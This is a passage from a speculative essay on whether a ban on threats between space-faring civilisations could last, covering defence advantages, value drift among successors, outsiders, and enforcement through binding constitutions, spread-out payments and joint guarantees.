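The author concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than the attacker, and that this advantage grows with distance. Within a single galaxy, attack and defence would be much more evenly matched. Most galaxies would therefore end up under one faction, perhaps after a short early war, and stay that way.

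Territories that are hard to conquer would both help and hurt the ban. Bob would have less reason to strike first as Alice grew, because she couldn't easily conquer him later. But if Alice broke the ban, the others couldn't force her to comply. They could only withhold trade or take resources already outside her control. If each faction held a whole galaxy, most threats between factions would have to cross intergalactic space.

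One especially relevant exception is an attacker who hates what the defender does. The author thinks such an attacker might fight a war even if it would lose more than it gained. Values about what happens anywhere in the universe could supply that motive. For example, Bob might attack Alice to stop her mistreating animals. The analysis leaves out alliances, diplomacy and espionage. The philosopher Phil Torres describes space colonisation in Hobbesian terms, as a state of constant insecurity without a common government. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* rejects most of that picture, but accepts that plans for the distant future should take the risk of suffering into account.

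### Successors and outsiders

The parties who sign the ban may not be the ones who later decide whether to keep it. Ord points out that the values of a civilisation lasting billions of years might drift until they were very different. Alice's successors may never have agreed with the ban. Bob's successors may stop caring about animals and so see no reason to pay for inspections.

Even a small yearly risk that a signatory will reject the ban adds up. Suppose each of 100 signatories has a one in 10,000 chance every year of coming under a ruler who rejects it. The chance that none of them has done so is about 37% after 100 years, and about one in 22,000 after 1,000 years. The ban could survive a defector, since it has sanctions for dealing with one, but the parties should expect defectors.

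Present rulers are also easier to deter when their hold on power is stable, even if their government is unpleasant. If Alice's ruler has a 0.1% chance each year of losing office and cares little about what happens afterwards, that risk adds to her discount rate. Doubling the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% cuts the multiple for a 1,000-year delay from 368 to 68.

Some parties will never have signed the ban. They could be holdouts, colonists who left before the agreement, or civilisations that began elsewhere. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) models how one expanding civilisation limits another. Almost any plausible sighting of such a civilisation, even at an extreme distance, would mean that our own expansion would be limited by a border with theirs. The two civilisations would have had no chance to agree on a ban before they became neighbours.

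Outsiders can make threats without breaking any promise, and a signatory might hire one to threaten Bob on its behalf. The sample clause would then cover the signatory but not the outsider. The signatories could still offer to trade with outsiders who join, and refuse to honour concessions that outsiders had extorted. Neither step would have much effect on someone who wanted only the concession from them.

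### Making the ban last

The parties could bind their successors before anyone leaves. Each settlement could start with a constitution and AI systems that refuse to make threats, and the others could inspect both before departure, when nobody has yet grown strong enough to ignore the rest. Binding successors in advance may also be the only remedy that works where sanctions can't reach. In Olson's model, a civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light ends up with seven-eighths of its volume in places from which no message can ever reach home. Colonies there could still threaten one another.

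Ord likewise thinks that civilisations would want to set their outposts on a good course before isolation. But Olson notes that plans which depend on distant colonies sharing one goal need values to stay very consistent over cosmic time. Binding successors might reduce each signatory's yearly risk of defection in the example from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The chance that all 100 signatories still kept the ban would then fall to 37% after 10,000 years instead of 100, which is much longer but still short compared with the life of a galaxy.

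Binding successors tightly could also preserve mistakes. Forethought lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent a very good future. Keeping the definition of a threat open to review would limit this danger. The parties could also let most of the rules lapse when contact ends, since Ord expects isolation to allow each outpost more liberty. However, the rule against devices that would carry out a threat after isolation should remain.

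Another option is to make sure Alice always has trade to lose. This needs no common government, and Forethought expects some reasons for trade to survive even among very advanced parties. Some parties will want rocky planets to live on, and others will want beautiful regions to preserve. They will also differ in how much they value nearby places, how long they are willing to wait and how much risk they accept. Trade based on different forecasts would probably decline, because everyone would have excellent advice.

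Many of these deals are one-time swaps, and after the last one Alice would have nothing to lose by breaking the ban. The parties could avoid this by spreading payments over time. Suppose Bob pays for Alice's signature in yearly instalments and stops if she breaks the ban. Her average gain from threatening him is 9.45, and he would pay at most 14.5 in total, which at a discount rate of 0.1% is equivalent to 0.0145 a year for ever. Losing the instalments would deter her only if they stopped within about 430 years of her gain. This method would therefore work in close contact, but in slow contact only if Bob's refusal to pay reaches her with little extra delay. The instalments could also turn into tribute, with Alice asking for a little more every century to keep observing the ban.

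Finally, several parties could jointly guarantee the ban by promising to act together against anyone who broke it. If Alice broke it, she would lose her trade with all of them at once. The guarantee could survive the decline of any one member, and it might also deter outsiders. However, each guarantor gives up its own trade with Alice when it punishes her, so each would prefer to leave the punishment to the others. Over long distances, it would take a very long time for anyone to learn who had kept their promise.

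The guarantors could reduce the delay in imposing sanctions by mixing their territories, so that each held some resources close to every other. Each would then have something to lose within reach of the rest. But if attack is easier at short range, mixed territories would also be harder to defend than whole galaxies, so the parties would have to give up some security against conquest to enforce the ban quickly.
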